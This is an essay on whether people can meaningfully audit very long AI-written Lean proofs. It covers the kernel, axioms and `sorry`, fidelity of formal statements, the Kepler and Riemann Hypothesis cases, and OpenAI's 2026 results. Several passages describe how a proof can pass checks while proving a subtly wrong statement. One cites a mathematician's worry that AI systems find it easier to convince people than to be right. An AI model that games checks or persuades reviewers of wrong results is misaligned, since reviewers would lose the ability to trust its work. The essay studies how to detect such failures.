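# Whether people can meaningfully audit formal proofs and semantic diffs produced by AI systems

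## What the reviewer is asked to approve

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. People write the definitions, statements and proofs as code in a program called a proof assistant. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is now the most widely used proof assistant; others include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. Engineers also use proof assistants to prove that software meets its specification, a formal statement of what the software must do.

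People used to write formal proofs slowly, by hand. AI systems now write them too, at lengths that nobody will read. One proof from 2026, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 17 million lines. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences. The agents produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs within weeks, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. Machine checking can do part of this review, but a person still has to approve the rest. A very small example shows what the rest consists of.

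### A theorem in three lines

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = 2 × k for some k. The middle line is the theorem that n + n is even for every n. The last line is the proof, which uses n itself as k and relies on the library lemma `Nat.two_mul`, which is the equation 2 × n = n + n. The suffix `.symm` reverses it to n + n = 2 × n.

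The definitions, lemmas and theorems in a formal proof make up a network, the proof graph, with a link wherever one item uses another. Here the graph is tiny:

```
double_even ──> IsEven ──────> multiplication
     │
     └────────> Nat.two_mul ─> addition, multiplication
```

In large projects, mathematicians often draw this map, which they call a blueprint, before filling in the proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes one for the prime number theorem. Volunteers had been working on it piece by piece on weekends, and it was finished at a two-week workshop in June 2025.

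Lean expands the three lines into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Only the kernel's check determines whether the proof is accepted, so a bad step fails even if the automation that searched for the proof has bugs or the AI system that wrote the bottom line was guessing. Nobody has to read the bottom line, because readers can trust one modest program instead of millions of lines of proof. Specialists have examined that program for years, and others can write it again independently as a cross-check.

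An author can get an unproved claim past Lean in two ways. The first is to declare it as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that related objects become equal once an author decides to treat them as one. An author who adds a false fourth axiom can prove anything. The second is to write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean compiles the file with a warning and treats the gap as if an axiom had filled it. One command prints every axiom that a theorem depends on, including `sorry`, so a reviewer can check for both problems by reading a short list.

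The reviewer still has to check the two upper lines, and no such list helps with them. Suppose the author had swapped two letters in the definition, so that it ended `∃ k, k = 2 * n`. A number n would then count as even if some number is twice n, which is true of every n, so 3 and every other number would be even. The bottom line would need a small repair, which any competent prover could supply, and the kernel would then accept the whole file with no `sorry` and no unusual axiom. A semantic diff of the two versions would show that 3 now counts as even, whereas a text diff would show only the swapped letters.

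### Valid, faithful, understood

When someone announces that a machine has verified a result, people often conflate three questions: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement and all the definitions it depends on mean what people intended (its fidelity), and whether anyone understands why the statement is true. The kernel checks only the first. The version with the transposed letters, for example, is valid but has no fidelity. A statement can also be both valid and faithful without any living person understanding why it is true.

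Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, distinguish validity from fidelity in much the same way. Their third layer, significance, differs slightly and covers whether the result is new and whether it matters. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who helped to lead the prime number workshop, illustrates this in the Simons Foundation article: Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but no journal would publish it. Understanding deserves its own place here because a reader who sees why a theorem holds has some chance of noticing that the formal version holds for the wrong reason.

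The audit surface is what the reviewer has to read after the machine has finished. In the example, it is two lines and a list of axioms. It can be far larger, because it includes every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The proof graph shows what is in it and what is not. The reviewer can skip `Nat.two_mul` because it supports only the proof, but a mistake in `IsEven` changes the theorem.

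### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before machines could write interesting proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification of software was bound to fail. Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They describe a proof as a message that its author tries out on a colleague at the blackboard, then circulates as a draft, then submits to referees. Readers who believe the theorem restate it in their own terms, and some generalise it, use it as a lemma or connect it with another field. Each of these steps could expose an error, and confidence in the theorem grows when none is found.

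Reading alone is not very reliable, as De Millo and colleagues readily admitted. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a case from their own time, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. A third proof, by other people, eventually tipped opinion. De Millo and colleagues concluded that mathematicians' errors are corrected over time by other mathematicians, and hardly ever by formal logic.

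De Millo and colleagues wrote that program verifications "cannot really be read", and so nobody restates them, generalises them or borrows from them. They pictured a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns some hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". He can believe it blindly or not at all. Even if the verification is right, it shows only that the program agrees with its specification. He still knows little about whether the program is safe or what it does outside the limits someone thought to specify.

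Part of "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" has aged badly. The paper ruled out fully automated verification and predicted that the machine's message would never read "VERIFIED" for any real program. It also treated reading as the only way to gain confidence in a derivation, but a proof kernel can also provide that confidence, and it checks the last step of a long proof as carefully as the first. The paper's complaint that a verification might not survive a one-line change to the program has also lost much of its force, now that a machine can write the new proof and check it.

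"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) makes two brief objections that have lasted better than its main argument. The first is that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". This is the fidelity problem. The second is that checking a program against its specification has value only if the two come from independent sources. When a test fails, programmers change the program to fit the specification, or the specification to fit the program, and the two gradually stop being a check on each other. When an AI system writes both the specification and the code that satisfies it, they are not independent from the start.

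They also doubted that specifications would be easy to read. Computing the French national railway's payroll took more than 3,000 pay rates, and they thought the specification of a large system was often about as big as the system itself.

### Fetzer's gap and the replies to it

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument against verification in *Program verification* (1988), based on the distinction between algorithms and programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and a proof can establish its properties conclusively. A program running on a computer causes physical events, and we learn from experience what a physical system will do. A proof of the program's behavior therefore holds only if the machine matches its abstract description, and no further proof can show that it does, because the machine is not a formal object.

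*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter from ten specialists, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and its target a straw man. They wrote that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that the technical literature carefully stated the limits of proof. In a reply printed beneath the letter, Fetzer named C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, as someone who did promise such a guarantee.

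The more useful replies granted the gap and disputed its size. The logician Jon Barwise collected several of them for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He reports that Bevier, Smith and Young answered that a physical logic gate is so close to its mathematical description that the difference is inconsequential, and that anyone who rejects this link must also reject mathematical physics. Dobson and Randell criticized both sides. They argued that verifiers had oversold their work, and that Fetzer had missed that a proof can be evidence that a program will run correctly without guaranteeing it. Barwise himself saw an ordinary case of applied mathematics, in which people prove theorems about a model and learn from experience how far to trust it. He considered computers among the better-modelled things in the world.

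Barwise was much less optimistic about what lies outside the computer. He warned that errors often enter when someone translates an English description into a formal one, and that many bugs in released software occur because the designers failed to foresee a situation or a kind of user, rather than because of programming mistakes.

Defenders of verification still answer in this spirit. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) accepts that every assumption about the machine needs somebody's attention, "though not necessarily by formal verification". Fetzer (1990) came to a similar position in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a post to an online discussion group. He held that proofs of correctness give relative and inconclusive evidence about performance and are one of several methods of assessing software. One of his opponents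 replied that he could disagree with effectively none of it.

The same discussion accidentally produced a better example of lost fidelity than any in the articles. To show where proof beats testing, Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois recalled patients killed by a medical machine that, as he had heard it, emitted too much power after an operator's typing error. He would have limited the power in the one routine that switched the beam on, so that he knew the program could never set the power to a fatal level. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25, replied that it had in fact released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have stood between the beam and the patient. On her account, Johnson could have correctly proved that the power stayed within his limit, and the patients would still have died.

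Fetzer's outside object was a physical machine. Kallel and El Louadi apply his reasoning to the meaning of a mathematical question. They credit him with the insight, though the 1979 paper's remark about informal requirements is closer to their argument. A mechanical check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q can only compare formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, called S′. Whether S′ means the same as Q is then the original problem again, and adding another formal version only postpones it.

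They conclude that the regress has to end in an unaided human judgement, though strictly it only has to end in something other than a proof. It could end in a language model's opinion on whether a statement in Lean matches a question in English, which is fallible evidence, as a person's opinion is. Nor does it follow that the judgement must be hard. Deciding whether a definition captures the idea of evenness takes a little thought, but deciding whether 3 ought to count as even takes none, and the second judgement is enough to expose the transposed letters. How often people get such judgements right is an empirical question that the philosophy does not settle.

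### When an approval is worth something

An audit is meaningful if the reviewer is clearly more likely to approve a sound artefact than a faulty one. Otherwise, approval is not evidence that the artefact is sound. Since the kernel has already checked validity, "faulty" here mostly means that the formal statement does not match what people intended.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 artefacts are sound, and that a reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. She approves 855 sound artefacts and 60 faulty ones, so 93.4% of those she approves are sound, compared with 90% before review. A stricter reviewer might approve the same 95% of sound artefacts but only 20% of faulty ones. Of the 875 he approves, 97.7% are sound. All these figures are illustrative.

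| Illustrative reviewer | Sound artefacts approved (of 900) | Faulty artefacts approved (of 100) | Share of approved artefacts that are sound | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 90% | 900 |
| Approves 60% of faulty ones | 855 | 60 | 93.4% | 895 |
| Approves 20% of faulty ones | 855 | 20 | 97.7% | 935 |

The last column can be misleading. The reviewer who approves everything without reading gets 900 verdicts right. The one who reads catches 40 faults but also rejects 45 sound artefacts, so she gets 895 right. When most artefacts are sound, the overall rate of correct verdicts is a poor measure of whether the review does any good. The share of faulty artefacts that get through is a better one.

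The starting share also matters. If only half of the artefacts were sound, approval from the lenient reviewer would raise confidence from 50% to about 61%, and approval from the strict one would raise it to about 83%. For a new AI system, the starting share may be unknown. The approval rate for faulty artefacts is also hard to estimate, because someone must already know which artefacts are faulty, and people rarely know this outside experiments with planted errors.

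## Two proofs too long to referee: the Kepler conjecture and the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians faced a proof too long to referee long before AI systems could write one. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the face-centred cubic packing, the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. This packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) describes what happened when they submitted it.

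### Twelve referees

The conjecture already had a history of false proofs. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley claimed a proof, and Hales answered with explicit counterexamples in a dispute that damaged the field for several years. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* gave the new proof to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years before giving up from exhaustion. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, a delay Hales attributes to lingering doubts.

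Popular accounts usually say that the panel spent four years on the proof and declared itself 99% certain, but Hales gives neither figure. A verdict of 99% would be hard to interpret anyway, because nobody knows how often a tired panel passes a faulty proof of this kind.

The proof was hard to referee because it relies on computer calculations that referees cannot redo by hand, though they can follow the prose, which runs to 300 pages in the later version. The proof first cuts space into cells, which reduces the conjecture to a question about one ball and its near neighbours. If a denser packing existed, the neighbours of some ball in it would form a pattern that can be drawn as a planar graph (a network whose lines do not cross), and this graph would have to meet a long list of conditions. One computer program lists every graph that meets them. A second eliminates the listed graphs one at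 a time by linear programming, a standard method of optimising under linear constraints. A third proves about a thousand inequalities that the argument needs.

The editors admitted this in a policy they issued with the paper. Under this policy, referees might not check the computer part of such a proof line by line, but would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors. So the referees could judge only the authors' precautions for the largest part of the argument. For example, Hales and Ferguson had each written their own code for the inequalities, one in C and one in C++, and compared the two versions.

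The written part of the proof also had errors. In *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) listed errata in the published proof and added a long addendum to fill a gap in one argument. They found the gap after the referees had finished, while preparing the text for computer verification.

### Flyspeck

Hales started a formal proof out of frustration, calling it an effort to bypass the referees. The project, Flyspeck, took an international team an estimated 20 work years and finished in 2014. The proof is about half a million lines long, most of it written for the proof assistant HOL Light. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three parties have run every part of the check: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee.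 Mark Adams also exported the main part to another proof assistant, HOL Zero, and confirmed it there.

Flyspeck formalised a different version of the proof from the one the referees had read. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to cut up space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. The inequalities in the formal proof are completely different from those of 1998, so it supports the theorem but doesn't show that the original argument was right.

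The formal proof also left one step that people had to check by reading. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had classified the graphs in a third proof assistant, Isabelle. The team translated the statement of that classification into HOL Light by hand, and the rest of the proof takes it as an unproved postulate. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Isabelle's kernel checks the proof of the original statement, and HOL Light's kernel checks the proof that relies on the translated one, but neither can check that the two statements agree. If the translation were wrong, both proofs would still be valid, but together they would not prove the Kepler conjecture.

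To help readers match the rest of the formal proof to the written version, Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings*, the team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, that appears in both. Keeping the two consistent took considerable effort, and Hales would want software to do it in any second attempt.

### One constant for each packing

Hales and his colleagues took pains to keep the final statement short. They represent a packing V by the centres of its balls, which have radius 1, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. In words, the formal theorem is:

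```
for every packing V
  there is a constant c such that
    for every r ≥ 1:
      (number of centres within r of the origin) ≤ (π/√18)·r³ + c·r²
```

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing both sides of the inequality by r³ gives a bound on density, π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls at the edge of the container, and it approaches zero as the container grows.

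Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, noticed that in the book the constant c depends on the packing. Hales confirms that the same is true of the formal theorem. The phrase "for every packing" comes before "there is a constant", so each packing may have its own c. If the order were reversed, a single c would have to work for all packings, which is a stronger claim.

The weaker claim is enough for Kepler's conjecture because c/r tends to zero as r tends to infinity, whatever the value of c for a given packing. *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales 2008), the posted text of the original proof's final part, also has a separate constant for each packing and treats the conjecture as a claim about density in that limit. The formal theorem matches what its authors intended.

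The theorem gives no information about finite packings, though, so it can't tell you how many balls fit in a real box. For any packing of N balls, the inequality holds automatically with c = N, since N is never more than N·r². Scharf wanted a version that does limit finite packings, and worked through the written proof to get it. The errors come from balls near the container's surface. Their centres lie in a shell around the surface, and since the balls cannot overlap, at most (r+5)³ − (r−5)³ = 30r² + 250 of them fit. By carrying bounds of this kind through the whole argument, Scharf got one constant for all packings, c = 24,373. This constant is far from the best possible. Since density can never exceed 1, the bound excludes nothing until the container's radius is about 94,000 times that of a ball.

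Scharf also found a slip in a lemma that the book states for a broad class of functions, although a step in its proof works only for sufficiently short edges. The slip is harmless because the book applies the lemma only to a function that is zero for longer edges.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its estimated value.

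On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, gives the code's exact size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The five main theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four forms of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which play the role of the zeta function for primes in arithmetic progressions.

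Alpöge chose not to publish a paper. The prose version he had drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In the note, which Mint (2026) quotes, he wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

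At ten seconds a line, reading the code once would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. Flyspeck would take about 1,400 hours at the same pace. Most mathematicians would need far more than ten seconds for an unexplained line of Lean.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a short list of things to ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. OpenAI had put out hundreds of such results in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the list:

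1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof met all four criteria. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), goes through each criterion in turn.

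For the first, Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted, rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and its relatives to the library, together with a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result that would have been hard to prove from faulty definitions. The specification was independent of the proof, as De Millo and colleagues had demanded, because different people had published it more than a year before the proof existed.

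Dozens of people compiled the code, and all obtained the same export file, a plain record of the finished proof with Lean's conveniences removed. Maier adds that the Mathlib files in the archive matched the official ones byte for byte, and that a build in a sandbox with no network access produced the same export. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The third question is needed because code that compiles may not have proved the intended theorem. A long library could define its own zeta function under the familiar name, and the final theorem would still look right. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's discussion board, warned of simpler tricks, such as placing contradictory variables just before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof would be valid but would not show that the theorem is true.

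Comparator, a tool documented in Lean's package registry, deals with this. The reviewer writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The claimant's library is the "solution". The reviewer also lists the permitted axioms and can ask for a second kernel. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool, con-leche, both found that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file. Reviewers then needed to read only the challenge file and its imports.

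For the last question, volunteers ran the proof through several kernels. Lean has had bugs, but the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. A flaw in Lean's logic would be worse, because every faithful version would share it. To address that, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Most of the checkers worked from the export, which is inert data, so any malicious code in the original files could not run there.

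The results below come from Maier and Head Topics and, for the two Tenet checkers, from the Chinese report ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | The official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| lean4lean | Separate implementation | Accepted all files, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on computing steps |
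| nanoda | Written in Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the export in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the export |
| Tenet and tenet-jvm | Written in C# and Java | Accepted the proof |
| Lean's own kernel, whole export at once | Default and stricter "paranoid" modes | No verdict by the morning of 22 November |

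The last row is hard to reconcile with the previous day's joint statement, which listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had passed the export. Maier reports that the kernel had accepted every file separately, but that its runs over the full export had not finished. The kernel stages of the official Comparator run on the main proof, the run Buzzard was waiting for, had not finished either. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) also says that some runs were still in progress on 22 November. Strictly speaking, then, the communities announced success before the tools Buzzard had named were done.

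The later coverage does not give the outcome of those runs. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report from about ten days after the release, records further successful checks and no documented fundamental error. Those runs matter less now because there is a second, much shorter proof of the same five theorems. ITHome reports that the shorter proof has passed Lean's own kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron.

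### What people read

Between them, the checks reduced what people had to read from 17 million lines to one definition and whatever it rests on. In Mathlib the definition is essentially this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

For every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because mathematicians leave zeta undefined there, but by convention every function in Lean has a value everywhere.

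The harder part is `riemannZeta`. A newcomer might mistakenly define it by the infinite sum, which diverges when the real part of s is 1 or less. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so every such s would count as a zero, and the hypothesis would be false. That error would do little harm, because nobody could prove the resulting statement. The dangerous errors make a statement easier to prove, for example by replacing zeta with a function that has no zeros.

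Mathlib's definition is more roundabout, but a reader does not have to follow the construction. The library also contains proofs that the function equals the sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so a reader can confirm that the definition is correct by reading the statements of those two results. Maier reports that people in the community read the definitions by hand and found that they express the classical hypothesis.

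In their joint statement, the communities vouched only for the Riemann Hypothesis. The comparison tools also matched the other four theorems to their formal statements, but someone still has to read those statements. They cover only Dirichlet L-functions, while many mathematicians use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for claims about much larger families of L-functions.

### A check through Robin's inequality

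People who distrust the definition of zeta have another way in. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the divisors of n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Robin's theorem is that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every whole number n above 5040,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, so that e^γ is about 1.781. At 5040 itself the inequality fails, since σ(5040) = 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds with little to spare, 39,312 against about 39,877. As kwnorton, in *The Absurd Mathematician*, describes it, a computer could test one number after another for ever, and the hypothesis is the claim that it would never find a failure.

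Primes connect divisors to zeta. A number has an unusually large σ(n) for its size when it has many small prime factors, and σ(n)/n is always less than the product of p/(p − 1) over the primes p that divide n. Over all primes up to x, that product is close to e^γ · ln x. If n is the product of those primes, ln n is close to x, which is why ln ln n appears in the inequality. The accuracy of these approximations depends on how evenly the primes are spread, which the zeros of zeta control. A zero off the line would make the primes uneven enough for the inequality to fail for some n.

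Someone had already formalised the step from Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Robin's inequality. Volunteers joined it to Alpöge's proof to get a machine-checked proof of the inequality. To understand the final statement, a reader needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant, with no zeta function, complex numbers or zeros. This checks the result against the true Riemann Hypothesis, because even if Mathlib's `riemannZeta` were subtly wrong, the inequality would still be proved, and the hypothesis would follow from it by Robin's theorem, which mathematicians proved on paper.

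According to Maier, this combined result also passed a complete Comparator run. A proof of Robin's inequality by way of the Riemann Hypothesis has to include a proof of the hypothesis, so this run presumably covered most of what the unfinished run was meant to cover.

### Certified but not digested

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A claimed proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can blow up, which people could read, came first. A similar claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which was readable but incomplete, came second. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

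Tao's scale measures something other than correctness, as a fourth announcement made the same day shows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Mathematicians were still working through the draft when Understanding AI reported on it, so the problems may turn out to be repairable. At that point, though, Masullo's proof was in doubt even though people could read it, while the unreadable proof was not in doubt.

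Some mathematicians quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge thought Alpöge should have waited. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics is why something is true "and this doesn't answer it at all", and Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, then at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept it.

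Volunteers began by mapping the code. An analysis by the rh-trim project showed that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, while the rest builds the theory the argument needs, much of it new to Mathlib. Deleting everything the main theorems never use saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries and then folded it up again, though some parts needed new arguments.

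At ten seconds a line, the compact version would take about 210 hours to read, or roughly five working weeks. The longer version, which has about 300,000 lines of code and a good deal of explanation, would take about 830 hours. Claude wrote all the code and explanation in both. When ITHome reported on the rewrite, no mathematician had yet read it through.

The best human-written account so far is by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who sets out the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, the proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects that must be highly divisible yet cannot be very large. These competing requirements lead to the exponent 1/2. Two much longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the Lean proof step by step. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has independently reviewed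 either in full.

Others are already building on the proof. On 29 November a company called Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields. Its Lean code takes three results from the literature as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that its only outside assumptions are those three. A person has to compare the axioms with the published theorems to determine whether they match, and nobody had settled this by the time of Root.cz's report.

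## OpenAI's Lean-checked results of 2026: who read the statements

The volunteers who approved the Riemann proof had to read one short definition that had already been vetted. Readers of OpenAI's earlier 2026 releases had a harder job. OpenAI released a prose proof in May, a set of short Lean statements full of new definitions in August, and a long manuscript with an accompanying Lean proof in September.

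### May: nine readers for one short proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the best possible exponent approaches 1 as n grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

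Mathematicians checked this result by reading it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) set out a simplified proof and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. Many steps on the grid share one length when the square of that length has many suitable prime factors, so Erdős got more pairs of points at the same distance by allowing more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of number systems of increasing degree. As the degree rises, the fixed primes split into more factors, which supply more numbers of absolute value 1, and these serve as unit steps between points. The simplified proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

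The readers also improved the argument. The model's proof used many primes at once. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime, such as 101, was enough. He then wrote *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cites a further "digestion" of the constructions that Terence Tao published in July.

Alon and colleagues are nine mathematicians who had more than a day with the proof, though Kallel and El Louadi describe the episode as five mathematicians digesting it within a day. OpenAI staff had asked one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the proof before the announcement because he knew the number theory it used. The bibliography of Alon and colleagues' paper also records a visit to a web page about the problem on 9 May, eleven days before OpenAI announced the proof. So the verdict came quickly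 in good part because OpenAI had found suitable readers in advance.

Not all nine checked everything. W. T. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in number theory for a detailed assessment. When he heard of the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of what AI could do, and learned from an email the next morning that the model had disproved it. An expert can evidently get a statement backwards when he hears it second-hand, but he would find it hard to go on making that mistake while reading the proof.

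Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the final argument takes only a few pages. He suggests that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns about the cases nobody hears of, since AI systems have often presented proofs that turned out to be wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for these systems to convince people than to be right.

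### August: 56 kilobytes of statements

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, with a Lean proof of each principal result. The release was careful by the field's standards. The proofs contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's three standard axioms. OpenAI put the theorem statements in separate challenge files and supplied settings, with a second kernel enabled, for Comparator, the tool that later matched the Riemann proof to its statement.

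Kallel, a strategy consultant, and El Louadi, of a management institute at the University of Tunis, measured the files for their preprint. The proofs total 20.6 MB and the twelve statement files 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. Once Lean has checked the proofs, a person has to read the statement files, about a quarter of one per cent of the code. The file for the most disputed result has 223 lines, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

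They then counted 38 theorem statements and 218 local definitions in the twelve files. Local definitions are ones written for a particular proof instead of imported from Mathlib. The file on spherical codes has 60 local definitions. Another file concerns the closest vector problem, on which some cryptography relies. The problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point. That file has 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Two of the ten results need only three local definitions each.

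The count is a rough measure. It counts a trivial abbreviation the same as a page of operator theory, and it does not separate definitions that duplicate Mathlib's from those that Mathlib lacked. People who formalise new research sometimes have to write their own definitions because Mathlib has none they can import.

### What one local definition costs

One of the 22 local definitions in the 223-line file is Kazhdan's property (T), which concerns how a group acts on a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles and possibly infinitely many dimensions. These actions move vectors without changing lengths or angles. A group has property (T) if every such action that moves some unit vectors by arbitrarily small amounts also leaves some non-zero vector fixed.

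The word "every" causes difficulty because Lean sorts its objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets, and a definition ranges over particular levels. OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. It therefore tests a group against fewer actions than the textbook definition does, so a group could in principle satisfy OpenAI's definition without satisfying the textbook one. Kallel and El Louadi flag the restriction for an expert to settle.

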